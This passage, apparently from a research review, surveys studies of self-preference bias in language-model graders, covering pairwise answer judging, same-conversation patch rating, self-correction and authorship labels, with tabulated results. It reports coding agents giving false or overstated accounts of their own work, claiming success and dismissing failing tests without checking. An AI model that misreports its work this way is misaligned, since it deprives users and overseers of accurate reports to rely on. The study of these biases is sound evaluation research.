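| Favoured other models' answers | Kimi-Linear-48B (−4), Mistral Nemo (−5), Llama 3.1 8B (−6), DeepSeek-R1 (−10), Kimi K2 Thinking (−10), Kimi-Dev-72B (−12), Llama 3.3 70B (−15), Hunyuan-A13B (−15), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (−23) |

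More models were biased against their own outputs than in favor of them, which suggests that self-preference is not a general trait of language models.

These numbers depend on the two scoring models, whose scores determine which answers count as equally good. The two models' scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 on average, about twice the margin within which two answers counted as equal. Three human experts sorted 1,000 of the answers into groups of equal quality, and agreed with the automatic method on 79.8% of a deliberately difficult set of pairs. That is decent agreement, but some pairs counted as equal may still differ in quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5's −23 could therefore mean that it grades its own answers too harshly, or that GPT-5 Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro overrate them.

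The subtraction also removes less than Yang and colleagues suggest. They count each pair of outside answers in both directions, so the comparison rate is half the share of pairs on which the model chose consistently. This corrects for models that switch answers when the order changes, but not for stylistic preferences. If LongCat prefers heavily formatted answers and also writes them, it will pick its own more than 43% of the time even if it doesn't favor them for being its own. Style may well matter here, as Chae and colleagues found no self-preference in blind grading when the work was a set of story elements, which had no writing style.

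Another substitute for an answer key is a panel of outside models. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes the win rate that a model gives itself and subtracts the win rate that three other models give it. The result is called the DBG score, for the difference between the biased judge and the "gold" judge. Qwen2.5-72B gave itself a 52.3% win rate against Llama-3.1-70B, and the panel gave it 54.5%, so its DBG score is −2.2 and it, if anything, slightly underrated itself. Comparing Qwen's rating only with Llama's, which gave Qwen 50.0%, would have suggested a slight bias in Qwen's own favor. In a check on 100 questions, human annotators agreed with the panel 74% of the time.

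### Do stronger models grade themselves more fairly?

The DBG scores suggest that larger models favour their own answers less. Against the same opponent, Qwen2.5 models' scores fell from 41.7 points at the smallest size (half a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model) to 2.1 at 14 billion. This seems to contradict the finding that stronger models back their own maths mistakes more often.

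A very weak grader can still get a high DBG score without any favouritism. If it picks answers at random, it gives itself a 50% win rate, so if the panel thinks it deserves 8%, its score is 42 points. Roytburg and colleagues applied their control to the chat answers that came with the DBG study, so we can check whether this happened. The table shows Qwen2.5 models that compared a worse answer with a better one from Llama-3.1-70B.

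| Size of grader (billions of parameters) | Vote for its own worse answer | Excess over other models' worse answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5 | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| 3 | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7 | 35.8% | +3.3 points |
| 14 | 24.9% | +9.2 points |
| 32 | 22.3% | +11.9 points |

The smallest model voted at close to chance. Larger models in this family voted for worse answers less often, which is why their DBG scores look better, but a larger share of their wrong votes went to their own answers. Both findings about size can therefore be right.

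Those results cover one family of models, and the pattern isn't universal. Yang and colleagues found no clear relation between the quality of a model's answers and its self-preference. When two answers differed by at least 2.5 points, 13 of the 20 models they tested picked the better one at least 80% of the time. Of those 13, six favoured themselves by more than 8 points, four disfavoured themselves by more than 8, and three were close to even. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked the better answer most often (87% of the time) and was also the most biased.

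Oddly, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, both built to reason at length, scored close to chance in that test even when one answer was plainly better. The prompt asked for a single letter, which may have suited them badly. Their negative self-preference scores probably don't mean much.

### Does it help to reason first?

Chen, Wei and colleagues found that graders backed their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned step by step before voting. Models trained to reason at length did best. The improvement was larger for maths and code than for factual questions, which makes sense because reasoning can expose a mistake in algebra but can't supply a fact the model never learned.

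However, fewer wrong votes need not mean less favouritism. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test on five models with their control in place and called the results inconsistent. With reasoning, the excess vote for the model's own mistakes on maths rose for three of the five models, and for Qwen2.5-14B it went from −2.8 to +18.4 points. But the excess fell for all five models on facts and for four of the five on code. The comparison is rough because the runs with reasoning covered several times as many wrong answers as the runs without.

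In later models too, a grader can become more accurate without becoming fairer. When Pombal and colleagues raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning from its default setting to high on IFEval, its share of correct verdicts rose from 84% to 92%, but the ratio of false passes for its own work to false passes for other models' work also rose, from about 1.0 to 1.6. The extra reasoning probably removed a larger share of its errors on other models' work than on its own. The amount of reasoning made little difference to GPT-5's ratio.

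Yang and colleagues also found that asking for an explanation before the verdict sometimes increased self-preference slightly. Asking for one is still worth doing because it generally makes verdicts more accurate, but it does not reliably reduce self-preference. In four strongly biased models, self-preference fell by 31.5% on average when the grader had to pick a winner separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the majority decided the verdict.

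### From answers to forecasts

The graders in these experiments saw the work they were judging and had little other information. A resolver can search the news and doesn't need to see the forecast, so ordinary resolution has no close counterpart to the pairwise experiments, where self-preference was strongest. It is more like the checklist experiments, since a resolver also decides whether a written condition holds. The resemblance is closer still for forecasting questions that ask for a name, because the grader sees the predictor's answer.

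Self-preference is probably smaller when a model grades its own forecasts than when it grades its own answers, because a forecast can turn out wrong even if the model made no mistake that it would repeat when grading. None of these experiments measured this difference.

The control used by Roytburg and colleagues could help measure whether a model favours its own forecasts when it resolves them. Two models would forecast the same questions and later resolve them without seeing the forecasts, while people established the true outcomes independently. Researchers would then take the questions where the first model's forecast was on the wrong side of 50% and count how often each model resolved them incorrectly. If the first model did so more often than the second, by more than their general error rates explain, it would be favouring its own forecasts. The test would need many questions, because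 few would provide evidence of self-preference. At the 4.9% error rate that Bosse and colleagues estimated for their resolver, a set of 1,499 questions would contain about 73 incorrect resolutions, and only those on questions that the model had also forecast wrongly could count.

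## Grading one's own work in the same conversation

A user told a coding agent that a program kept failing because some database tables were missing. The agent added code to create the tables and replied that they would now exist before any other part of the program accessed them. When the user restarted the server, the same errors came back. The agent looked again only after the user complained, and found that its routine threw away every database command because each one began with a comment.

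Yang, He and colleagues (2026) describe this exchange in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They also checked 435 reports that agents wrote about their own work in real sessions, and 37% contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond the evidence. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents had later admitted were wrong or unsupported, 69% overstated success. Errors also favored success in *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents. All nine final reports that contradicted the record of what the agent had done claimed that the work was complete, while none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure contradicted it.

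When agents' claims about their tasks are wrong, the claims are usually too generous. But agents may be lenient toward any work, not just their own. Testing whether it matters that the work is their own requires keeping the code fixed and changing only the conversation around it.

### One patch, three conversations

In their SWE-bench experiment, Khullar and colleagues had models grade their own patches in the same conversation. They used issues that a weaker model, Llama-70B, had failed to fix, which made plausible but broken patches more likely. Each model wrote its patch in a single step and rated it out of 10 in three formats.

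- **Fresh context:** the user's message contained the issue and the patch, described only as a proposed patch.
- **Same turn:** one message asked the model to write a patch and then rate it, so the patch and the rating stood in the same reply.
- **Next turn:** the patch stood in the conversation as the model's previous reply, and the user then asked for a rating of "the above patch".

The main measure was AUROC, here the chance that the model rates a working patch above a broken one (0.5 is guessing). AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 in the next turn and 0.89 in the same turn. The model therefore rated the broken patch higher in about 1 pair in 100 in a fresh context, compared with 11 in 100 in the same turn.

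AUROC fell because ratings rose more for broken patches than for working ones. Adding two points to every rating would have kept the patches in the same order and left AUROC unchanged. Working patches may have gained less partly because their ratings were already high and had little room to rise. Whatever the reason, a user who merges every patch rated 7 or above would merge more broken ones.

All ten models that Khullar and colleagues tested showed self-attribution bias in at least one setting, though not in every one. The bias didn't consistently decline when they let Claude Sonnet 4 reason more before answering. That test used ratings of how risky a patch was, so it is only indirect evidence about ratings of correctness.

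### The patch has to be the model's own

Khullar and colleagues also put one model's patch into the conversation as if another model had written it. For most pairs of models, this raised the rating little or not at all. The large increases came when a model rated a patch it had actually written and the conversation showed that patch as its own reply.

Testing a self-grader on a fixed set of patches can miss this bias. It is convenient to collect patches with known test results and have the model rate them all, but those patches usually come from other models or from people. In the next-turn format, AUROC was 0.99 on another model's patches, the same as in a fresh context, but 0.92 on the model's own. A developer relying on the stored patches would conclude that the format was harmless, set the acceptance threshold accordingly, and then let through more broken code than expected. A fair test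 has to make the model grade patches it has just written.

The size of that gap is a little uncertain because the paper describes the comparison in two ways. According to a figure caption, GPT-5 rated its own patches and Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's, but the main text describes Claude Sonnet 4 as the grader in both cases. If the caption is right, the change of grader could explain some of the difference between 0.99 and 0.92. The wider comparison of raters and authors supports the same conclusion and doesn't depend on this pair.

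Telling the model who wrote the patch affected its ratings much less than the patch's position in the conversation did. In fresh contexts, Khullar and colleagues tried prompts saying that the model had written the patch itself, that another model had written it, or nothing about its origin. A given model's average risk ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on the 10-point scale. Labels had a stronger effect in the story-element ratings that Chae and colleagues collected, where they moved average scores by 0.29 to 0.57 points.

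### Is it just seeing the text twice?

In an online discussion of the study, one reader wondered whether the ratings rose because the patch appeared in the conversation twice or because the model had written it. Repetition could plausibly make a patch more familiar and therefore more convincing.

The published prompts are evidence against the repetition explanation. In the next-turn prompt, the patch appears once, as the model's earlier reply, and the user's question refers to it without repeating it. The methods section says the patch is "resurfaced", so some experiments may have used a different layout. But repetition should also have raised the ratings of other models' patches in the same position, and those ratings mostly didn't change.

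The writing process is harder to rule out as a cause of the higher rating. The next-turn prompt printed in the paper contains no record of how the model arrived at the patch, and Khullar and colleagues removed the hidden reasoning before asking for a rating. Whatever raises the rating must therefore remain in the patch itself and its place in the conversation, but the experiment doesn't show what it is.

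Models showed little systematic leniency towards their own patches, compared with other models' patches, when they graded in a fresh context, but they clearly graded their own more leniently in the next-turn format. This comparison comes from the full set of cross-model ratings, which one of the study's authors shared in response to another reader's question.

This seems to clash with the strong bias that Pombal and colleagues found when GPT-5 graded its own failed code tests, with no shared conversation. But Khullar and colleagues averaged over working and broken patches together, which can hide a strong bias on the broken ones if a model writes few of them. Their cross-model averages are reassuring about fresh contexts in general, but they don't rule out bias when a strong model grades its rare failures.

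The same reader noticed that nearly every model seemed to rate GPT-5's patches below those of the much smaller GPT-5-nano. That is odd if the ratings track correctness as well as an AUROC of 0.99 suggests, and the discussion didn't resolve it.

### Harder patches in a fresh context

Other evidence suggests that 0.99 is far too optimistic for general use. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark whose fixes average 107 lines across about four files. One copy of a model wrote each patch. A second copy, in a fresh context, inspected the changed code and estimated the chance that the patch was correct. The second copy could read files but couldn't run the tests.

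| Model | Patches that worked | Average estimate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 |

These reviewers could barely tell good patches from bad ones. Their AUROC was about 0.4 lower than on Khullar and colleagues' tasks, while grading in the same conversation lowered it by only 0.07 to 0.10. The models and prompts also differed, so the comparison is loose, but the difficulty of the work probably matters more than whether the grading happens in the same conversation.

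Seeing a finished patch can also make a model overconfident that it works. In one case, a copy of the model that had seen only the task put the chance of success at 45%, because the fix depended on exact setting names that the model had no way to look up. A copy that read the finished patch put the chance at 82%, but the patch failed. Asking the reviewer to look for bugs lowered its estimates, but GPT-5.2-Codex lowered them equally for working and broken patches, so it became less overconfident without getting better at telling them apart.

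Kaddour and colleagues also ran a small test of self-preference, with 25 patches in each comparison. GPT's average estimate was 74% for its own patches and 51% for Gemini's, while Gemini's was 72% for its own and 91% for GPT's. Both reviewers rated GPT's patches higher, by 23 and 19 points, and those patches did work more often on the full set of tasks. Taken separately, the two gaps could be mistaken for a strong bias in GPT towards itself and in Gemini against itself. If both reviewers favour their own work equally, each adds about 2 points to its own patches. That figure is very rough with so few patches, but it agrees with Khullar and colleagues' finding that models are only slightly lenient towards their own work in a fresh context.

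### Longer sessions and newer models

Khullar and colleagues used short tasks and simple prompts, and tested models that developers have since replaced. They didn't study the long sessions in which people now use coding agents, where an agent may edit, test and report dozens of times before anyone asks whether the work is done. They also didn't test forecasts. A model that resolves a question in the same thread where it made the forecast would be in a position much like that of a model in the next-turn format, but it would base its verdict on news that arrived after the forecast, which ought to weaken the effect.

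*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence on long sessions. It tested ten agents, including ones running on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on building 73 software features in two to ten stages, with each agent working in one continuous session. Hidden tests checked every stage, but the agent never learned the results and had to build the next stage on its existing code, whether or not that code had passed.

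In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one, the agent never noticed the earlier error. Claude Opus 5.5 passed the most stages, but it missed earlier failures about as often (95.2%). Agents repaired the error in 34 of the 50 cases where they noticed one.

The agents' own tests barely separated good work from bad. About three-quarters of stages ended with the agent's tests passing, but the new code passed the hidden tests for that stage in only 52.7% of those. When the agent's tests ended in failure, the new code still passed the hidden tests 45.2% of the time. Agents also tended to dismiss failures without checking them. Of 367 stages that ended with a failing self-test, the agent called the failure unrelated or already present in 321, but it had run the test on the starting code to check in only 23 of those.

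An agent that writes tests for its own code is grading itself, and this can fail because the agent repeats its mistakes, as the theory predicts. If it misreads a requirement, it may write code that does the wrong thing and then a test that expects it. Wang and colleagues found 239 stages in which the hidden tests failed even though the agent's own tests covered every requirement and passed, and no earlier failure explained the result. In just over half of these, the cause was faulty logic or a misread specification.

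We can't tell how much of this comes from the shared conversation, because nobody asked the agents to go back over earlier stages and no grader in a fresh context examined the same code. Still, an explicit request doesn't guarantee a proper check. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) describes a session in which a developer asked an agent to re-verify a task item by item. The agent reported that all ten items were complete and the feature worked, but the developer's next message was an error about a missing database column.

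### The self-correction blind spot

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether models correct mistakes without being asked. Tsui planted the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, then let the model continue. The simplest errors were like "1 + 1 = 3". In Tsui's illustration, the model politely corrects a user who makes this mistake, but when the same sentence appears in its own reply, it ends the reply without correcting it.

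Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as the share of corrections that disappear when the error moves from the user's message into the model's own reply. If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is in the user's message and 28% of the time when it is in the model's reply, its blind spot is 1 − 28/80, or 65%. The average over 14 open models that don't reason at length before answering was 64.5%.

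The models had the knowledge to correct these errors, since they corrected them when they appeared in the user's text. Adding "Wait" after the error shrank the blind spot by 89% on average. Tsui traces the problem to training data. In several common training sets, the typical example contains no expression such as "wait" or "hold on", so models trained on them get few examples of a writer reconsidering. In two sets built from the output of reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 such expressions in one set and 170 in the other. Fine-tuning a small Llama model on 5,306 examples from one of these sets cut its blind spot by 76%. Models that reason at length had a small or reversed blind spot, so we can infer little about current systems from the 64.5% figure.

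It is also weak evidence of how many real mistakes a model could catch. Tsui tried the test on errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them when the same errors were presented as someone else's text. They may have missed the rest because they didn't know the right answer or made the same mistake again.

The planted errors had a large effect even though the models hadn't made them, whereas Khullar and colleagues found little effect when models rated other models' patches. The difference in task may explain this. A model asked for a rating is being asked to look for faults. Tsui's models received no such request, and those without much training in self-correction continued without correcting the errors.

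### When the grader can read the reasoning

A conversation may also contain the reasoning behind an answer, and fluent reasoning can persuade a grader no matter who wrote it. To separate this effect from self-attribution, Tu, Ni and Bi had Qwen3 models answer factual questions and then judge the answers (*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, 2026). In some runs the model judged its answer immediately after giving it, and in others it acted as an outside judge that saw the answer with or without the reasoning.

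| Model | Answers that were right | Passed as outside judge, answer only | Passed as outside judge, with reasoning | Passed straight after answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 36.6% | 53.7% | 61.7% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 41.4% | 60.2% | 70.9% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.9% | 85.1% | 83.9% | 79.5% |

For the two smaller models, seeing the reasoning raised the pass rate by 8 and 11 points, and judging straight after answering made almost no further difference. The largest model passed far too many answers in every format, but neither seeing the reasoning nor judging in the same conversation raised its pass rate. So on factual questions, these models showed no sign of self-attribution bias when the outside judge could also see the reasoning.

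This doesn't explain the code results, because the bias remained when Khullar and colleagues removed the hidden reasoning in the next-turn format. The tasks also differed. Tu and colleagues asked for a right-or-wrong verdict on a short fact, with no reasoning first, and a model that believes a false fact will probably accept it in any format.

Stronger judges used the reasoning differently. On one set of factual questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 43.0% of Qwen3-8B's answers without seeing the reasoning and 18.8% when it could read it. Most of the drop came from accepting fewer wrong answers, but it also rejected more right ones (10.2% of all answers, up from 2.2%). With reasoning from DeepSeek-V3.1, a stronger model, all the judges passed more answers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that model overseers in another setting also became stricter when they saw more detailed records of how a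 piece of work was done. They rejected up to 21 percentage points more correct work, and caught errors as reliably as before. The errors in that study were easy to spot, so it can't show whether a detailed record would help to conceal a subtle one.

### After a round of corrections

In a long session, an agent may have reviewed and repaired several things before it grades the next one. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, tested whether that history affects the grading. They gave three open models maths solutions that people had verified as correct, and counted how often the models wrongly reported an error. In some runs, the same model had already checked a different solution and responded to a request to repair it earlier in the conversation. In the control runs, the earlier exchange was of similar length but about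 something other than checking.

After the check and repair, false alarms fell in all 15 combinations of model and prompt wording, by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points. The model hadn't written the solution it was judging, so this is leniency rather than self-preference. As with self-attribution, the conversation history could have a larger effect than an instruction. For one Qwen model, the earlier exchange lowered false alarms by 3.6 points, while an explicit prompt to be lenient lowered them by 1.8, a drop that could have been due to chance.

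The leniency was mostly helpful here. With the main wording, the models' detection rate on a matching set of faulty solutions fell by only 0.3 to 1.6 points. One of the researchers read 50 of the false alarms from Ministral, the strictest of the three models, and judged 41 to be plainly mistaken. Ministral initially flagged 69% of correct solutions, so greater leniency could remove many false alarms. The same shift would make a grader that already passes too many faulty solutions less accurate.

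Letting the two Qwen models reason first reduced the effect to just over one point, because they then raised far fewer false alarms to begin with. The proportional drop was about as large as without reasoning. The result may not apply to all models. Mazaheri and Mazaheri tested no closed models, and they excluded two Gemma models whose verdicts hardly responded to changes in the prompt. One of these became slightly stricter after the earlier exchange. A resolver that works through a hundred forecasting questions in one conversation, correcting some of its verdicts, might also gradually become more lenient, but that would need its own test.

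A second review in the same conversation can be less accurate without being more lenient. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested how well Claude Opus 4.6 found 150 errors planted in code, documents and presentation scripts that it had generated. The score, F1, combines the share of planted errors found with the share of complaints that were right. A single review scored 27.1% in the original session and 28.6% in a fresh context, which was not a significant difference. A second review in the original session scored 21.7%. It made about as many complaints as the first, but fewer of them were right. Since the errors were planted, the test may have missed any leniency that a model shows specifically towards its own mistakes.

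A self-reviewer can even be too harsh. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, a 2026 study of models that answer, review and revise, found that self-review caught more errors than any other arrangement but also rejected 35% of the answers that were already correct. It produced no significant gain in accuracy. It did little damage mainly because the answering model kept 15 of 18 correct answers that the reviewer had rejected. The model changed the other three, and all three became wrong.

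## Why a model might favour its own work: recognition, familiarity and labels

Repeating the same mistake explains only part of why models back their own wrong answers. When Roytburg and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-72B's wrong answers with other models' wrong answers that ended in the same result, Qwen still gave its own about 8 percentage points more of the vote. There are three main explanations for this extra favour: a model may recognise its own text, favour any text it finds predictable, or respond to a label saying who wrote the work.

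### Recognising its own text

Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarise 1,000 news articles from each of two collections. They then showed each model its own summary next to one by another model or a person and asked, in separate conversations, which summary it had written and which was better. GPT-4 picked out its own summary 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Llama 2 could tell its summaries from people's but not from those of the GPT models.

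To test whether recognition affects preference, the researchers fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to pick out their own summaries of 500 articles. On the remaining 500 articles, both models recognised their own summaries more than 90% of the time and preferred them more strongly than before. Across the trained versions, preference rose roughly in a straight line with recognition. The effect was the same when the models were trained on one collection of articles and tested on the other.

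They also trained versions on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one. They trained another version to always answer "1" and one to answer at random. All of these versions fell on the same line, so those that happened to recognise their own text better also preferred it more. They also checked whether training had made the models write better summaries, which would have justified the preference. It hadn't, since judges chose the trained models' summaries slightly less than half the time.

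But fine-tuning changes more than recognition. The recognition and quality questions have almost the same form. Each gives the model two summaries of an article and asks for a "1" or "2". A model trained to reply with the number of its own summary may keep doing so when the question changes to quality. Fine-tuning also moved GPT-3.5's confidence from near 50% towards 0% or 100%. The recognition and preference scores are both averages of confidence, so a slight lean towards the model's own summaries could grow on both at once. The vowel and length tasks don't rule this out, because they also train a model to give a firm "1" or "2". Panickssery and colleagues accept that their experiments support a causal link but don't prove it.

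A cleaner test would change whether the model recognises its own writing without training it on a similar question. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) describes earlier work in which researchers found a direction in the internal activity of a small Llama 3 model that they could adjust to make the model treat a text as its own or as someone else's. Having the model grade the same text under both settings would be more convincing than the fine-tuning result.

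### Which comes first, recognising or preferring?

A model asked which text it wrote may pick the one it thinks is better. In *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (2024), models wrote "security questions" meant to tell one model from another, answered them, and tried to pick out their own answers. Claude Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, while GPT-3.5 chose its own over Claude Opus's only about 30% of the time, which is worse than guessing. This makes sense if both models were choosing the better answer, which is how *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the findings. If that is right, recognition and preference rise together because the model is making largely the same judgement in both cases.

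Many models are also bad at recognising their own text. *Know Thyself?* (2025) used texts from ten models and asked each model whether it had written a given text. Most scored below 90%, the accuracy they would have got by always answering no. When they had to name the author, they did little better than chance.

A model can react to its own text without being able to identify it. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) measured how uncertain models were about the next word while reading various responses. Each of five large open models was more certain when reading its own responses than when reading any other model's. The gap was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and grew with size. In one model, OLMo-3 32B, it first appeared during chat training, and at that stage only when the text was in the assistant's turn. This would be consistent with models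 rating a patch higher when it appears in their own earlier reply, although G. and Lindsey didn't measure ratings. They also found that models use a different internal mechanism to identify a reply as their own, so asking a model whether it wrote a text may not reveal this reaction.

The most relevant evidence from checkable work comes from Pombal and colleagues, who asked nine open models which outputs were their own. They then separated the outputs each model recognised as its own from those it didn't, and compared how often it wrongly passed each group with how often it wrongly passed unrelated models' work.

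| Work | Ratio when the model claimed the output | Ratio when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Code tests | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| Instructions such as "no commas" | 1.16 | 1.09 |
| Medical replies | 1.01 | 0.78 |

On code, the model favoured only work it identified as its own, and it graded the rest more strictly than usual. This fits the recognition explanation well, but the same split would appear if the model attributed code to itself because it rated that code highly, and to others because it rated it poorly.

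### Favouring predictable text

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. It is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among at each step, so if the model gives each word in the text a probability of one in four, the perplexity is 4. "The cat sat on the mat" has a lower perplexity than "the cat sat on the treaty". A model's own text usually has a low perplexity for that model, because it tends to write words to which it gives a high probability.

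Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether this explains self-preference. They had eight models from that period judge answers from a set of 33,000 chatbot conversations, each with two answers and a person's vote. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one. That difference of 52 percentage points was the largest bias among the eight models. In one case, a user asked for a list of blue items, and GPT-4's answer began by explaining that it couldn't see physical objects. When judging, GPT-4 preferred that answer to the plain list that people liked better.

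The 0.52 figure probably overstates GPT-4's bias. People preferred GPT-4's answer in about 88% of these pairs, so the few it lost probably include many near-ties, where any judge would often disagree with the human vote.

Wataoka and colleagues could also calculate perplexity for six open models. Four of the six favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did. When the difference in perplexity was the same, these four judged their own answers much as they judged other models' answers. On this account, a model favours its own text because that text is predictable to it, and would favour equally predictable text from another source just as much.

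However, Wataoka and colleagues couldn't obtain perplexities for GPT-4, the model whose bias most needed explaining. Also, oasst-pythia-12b, one of the four models that fit the theory, slightly underrated its own answers. Under the theory it should have overrated them, because it favoured predictable text and its own text was more predictable to it.

Pombal and colleagues tested the same idea on newer models. Within the quarter of outputs that each grader found most predictable, they compared the grader's own failures with those of unrelated models. If predictability fully explained the bias, the ratio would be about 1. It was 0.94 for instructions and 1.03 for medical replies, but 1.48 for code. Predictability may still explain some of the excess on code, because a quarter of all outputs is a wide band and a model's own code may be the most predictable part of it. Across all 12 graders,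 the ratio for code also rose with length, from 0.90 for the shortest quarter of a grader's own outputs to 5.32 for the longest, perhaps because long programs are harder to check.

Recognition and familiarity also overlap. G. and Lindsey traced part of a model's greater certainty on its own text to an internal signal of how surprising the last word was. Low surprise may therefore be one way a model recognises its own text, and an experiment that changes either recognition or familiarity will often change both.

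Familiarity has much less scope to bias a forecast resolver, because a forecast of "80%" has no prose style and the resolver bases its verdict on news reports that it didn't write. But perplexity depends on a text's content as well as its style. If the model rated the EU as likely to publish the recycled-plastic regulation on time, a report of on-time publication will have lower perplexity for that model than a report of a last-minute delay. A resolver that gives more weight to low-perplexity text would then lean towards the outcome that the same model forecast. None of these experiments tested for this bias. I expect it to matter mainly where sources conflict, since an entry in the Official Journal should settle the question anyway.

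### Being told who wrote it

Chae and colleagues tested how labels affect ratings of work that has no writing style. Ten models each made 30 sets of story elements, choosing 20 elements from a pool of 200 each time. The same models then rated the sets on a seven-point scale, first without labels. For each judge, Chae and colleagues formed 40 pairs, each matching one of the judge's own sets with another model's set that it had rated about equally. Some sets were used more than once. The judge then rated every set again, once labelled "your own selection" and once labelled as another language model's, so half of the labels were false.

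Sets with the "own" label scored 0.43 points higher on average than the same sets with the "other" label. Who had actually chosen the elements made no measurable difference to the scores. The table shows how much each label changed a judge's ratings compared with the ratings it gave without labels.

| Judge | Labelled as its own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | +0.13 | −0.52 |
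| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.18 | −0.44 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.15 | −0.39 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +0.08 | −0.27 |
| Grok 4.3 | +0.13 | −0.20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 |

Averaged over the ten judges, the "own" label raised ratings by about 0.15 and the "other" label lowered them by about 0.28, so roughly two-thirds of the effect comes from marking down work labelled as another model's. An independent grader that is told another model did the work may therefore be too harsh. But the sets have no correct score, so the experiment can't show which label brought the ratings closer to the truth.

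The effect was smaller when the judges rated written research proposals. The "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 on a ten-point scale and the novelty score by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12. The label may change what a judge expects of a proposal, for example that a language model's ideas will be hard to carry out. A simple preference for its own work wouldn't explain the lower feasibility score.

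When labels use real model names, the models' reputations can also affect the grading. Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude write blog posts and vote for the best one on each topic. Gemini gave its own posts 45% of its votes when they had no labels, 11% when they carried its own name and 51% when they carried Claude's. Claude's share of votes for its own posts rose from 47% to 60% under its own name and fell to 18% under Gemini's. With only ten topics, the exact figures are uncertain, but Gemini's votes are hard to explain as self-preference. They suggest that the models had learned to associate each other's names with different levels of quality. A test that uses real names can't separate the effect of those associations from favouritism.

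### Why stated authorship seemed not to matter for code

In the patch ratings collected by Khullar and colleagues, a statement about who wrote the code typically moved a model's average by no more than half a point on a scale from 0 to 10, or 5% of the range. The shift in the story experiment was 0.43 on a scale from 1 to 7, or about 7%, so the two results differ less than they appear to. The shift for research proposals was 0.20, or about 2%. The code ratings could contain an effect that large, and Khullar and colleagues would still have called the averages close.

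The task probably explains much of the remaining difference. Judges in the patch study assessed the security risk of patches with a known kind of flaw, and a judge that can point to the flaw has less reason to rely on who wrote the patch. A judge rating "tellability", one of the qualities in the story experiment, has no comparable flaw to point to. Chae and colleagues also used newer models, and the gap between the two labels in their table runs from 0.19 points for Llama 4 Maverick to 0.65 for Qwen3.6-35B, so the choice of judges alone could change the average a good deal. The wording of the labels differed as well. Separating these explanations would require giving the same judges both tasks with the same labels. I suspect the task matters most, because the labels had less effect on proposals than on story elements even with the same ten judges.

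### Changing the wording

If models favour text they recognise as their own, disguising the text should make them favour it less. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried this with multiple-choice questions about long passages. Each model chose an option and gave a reason, then compared its answer with another model's. Mahbub and Feng looked at pairs where the judge's own answer was wrong and the other was right, and dropped verdicts that changed when the order of the answers changed. In these pairs, judges were more likely to vote for answers they identified as their own (a correlation of 0.63).

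The lightest disguise replaced two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms. A separate model chose the words, and human raters saw no difference in quality. The table gives results for four of the nine judges.

| Judge | Chose the right answer: original | Chose the right answer: two words changed | Recognised its own: original | Recognised its own: two words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
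| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

Replacing two words with synonyms improved the verdicts by 3 to 7 percentage points, which is a lot for so small an edit. But three of the four judges still chose their own wrong answer about two-thirds of the time. Across all pairs, including those where the judge's own answer was right, accuracy rose for six of the nine judges but fell for some of the others, including DeepSeek-V3, which lost 2.8 points.

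These results are weaker evidence for recognition than they seem. Mistral could hardly ever identify its own answer, yet it favoured its own wrong answers 73% of the time and improved the most when words were replaced with synonyms. Familiarity would also explain that improvement, because a synonym makes a text less predictable to the model that wrote it. Mahbub and Feng showed that judges reacted more to edits in their own answers than in other models' answers, but either explanation would account for that.

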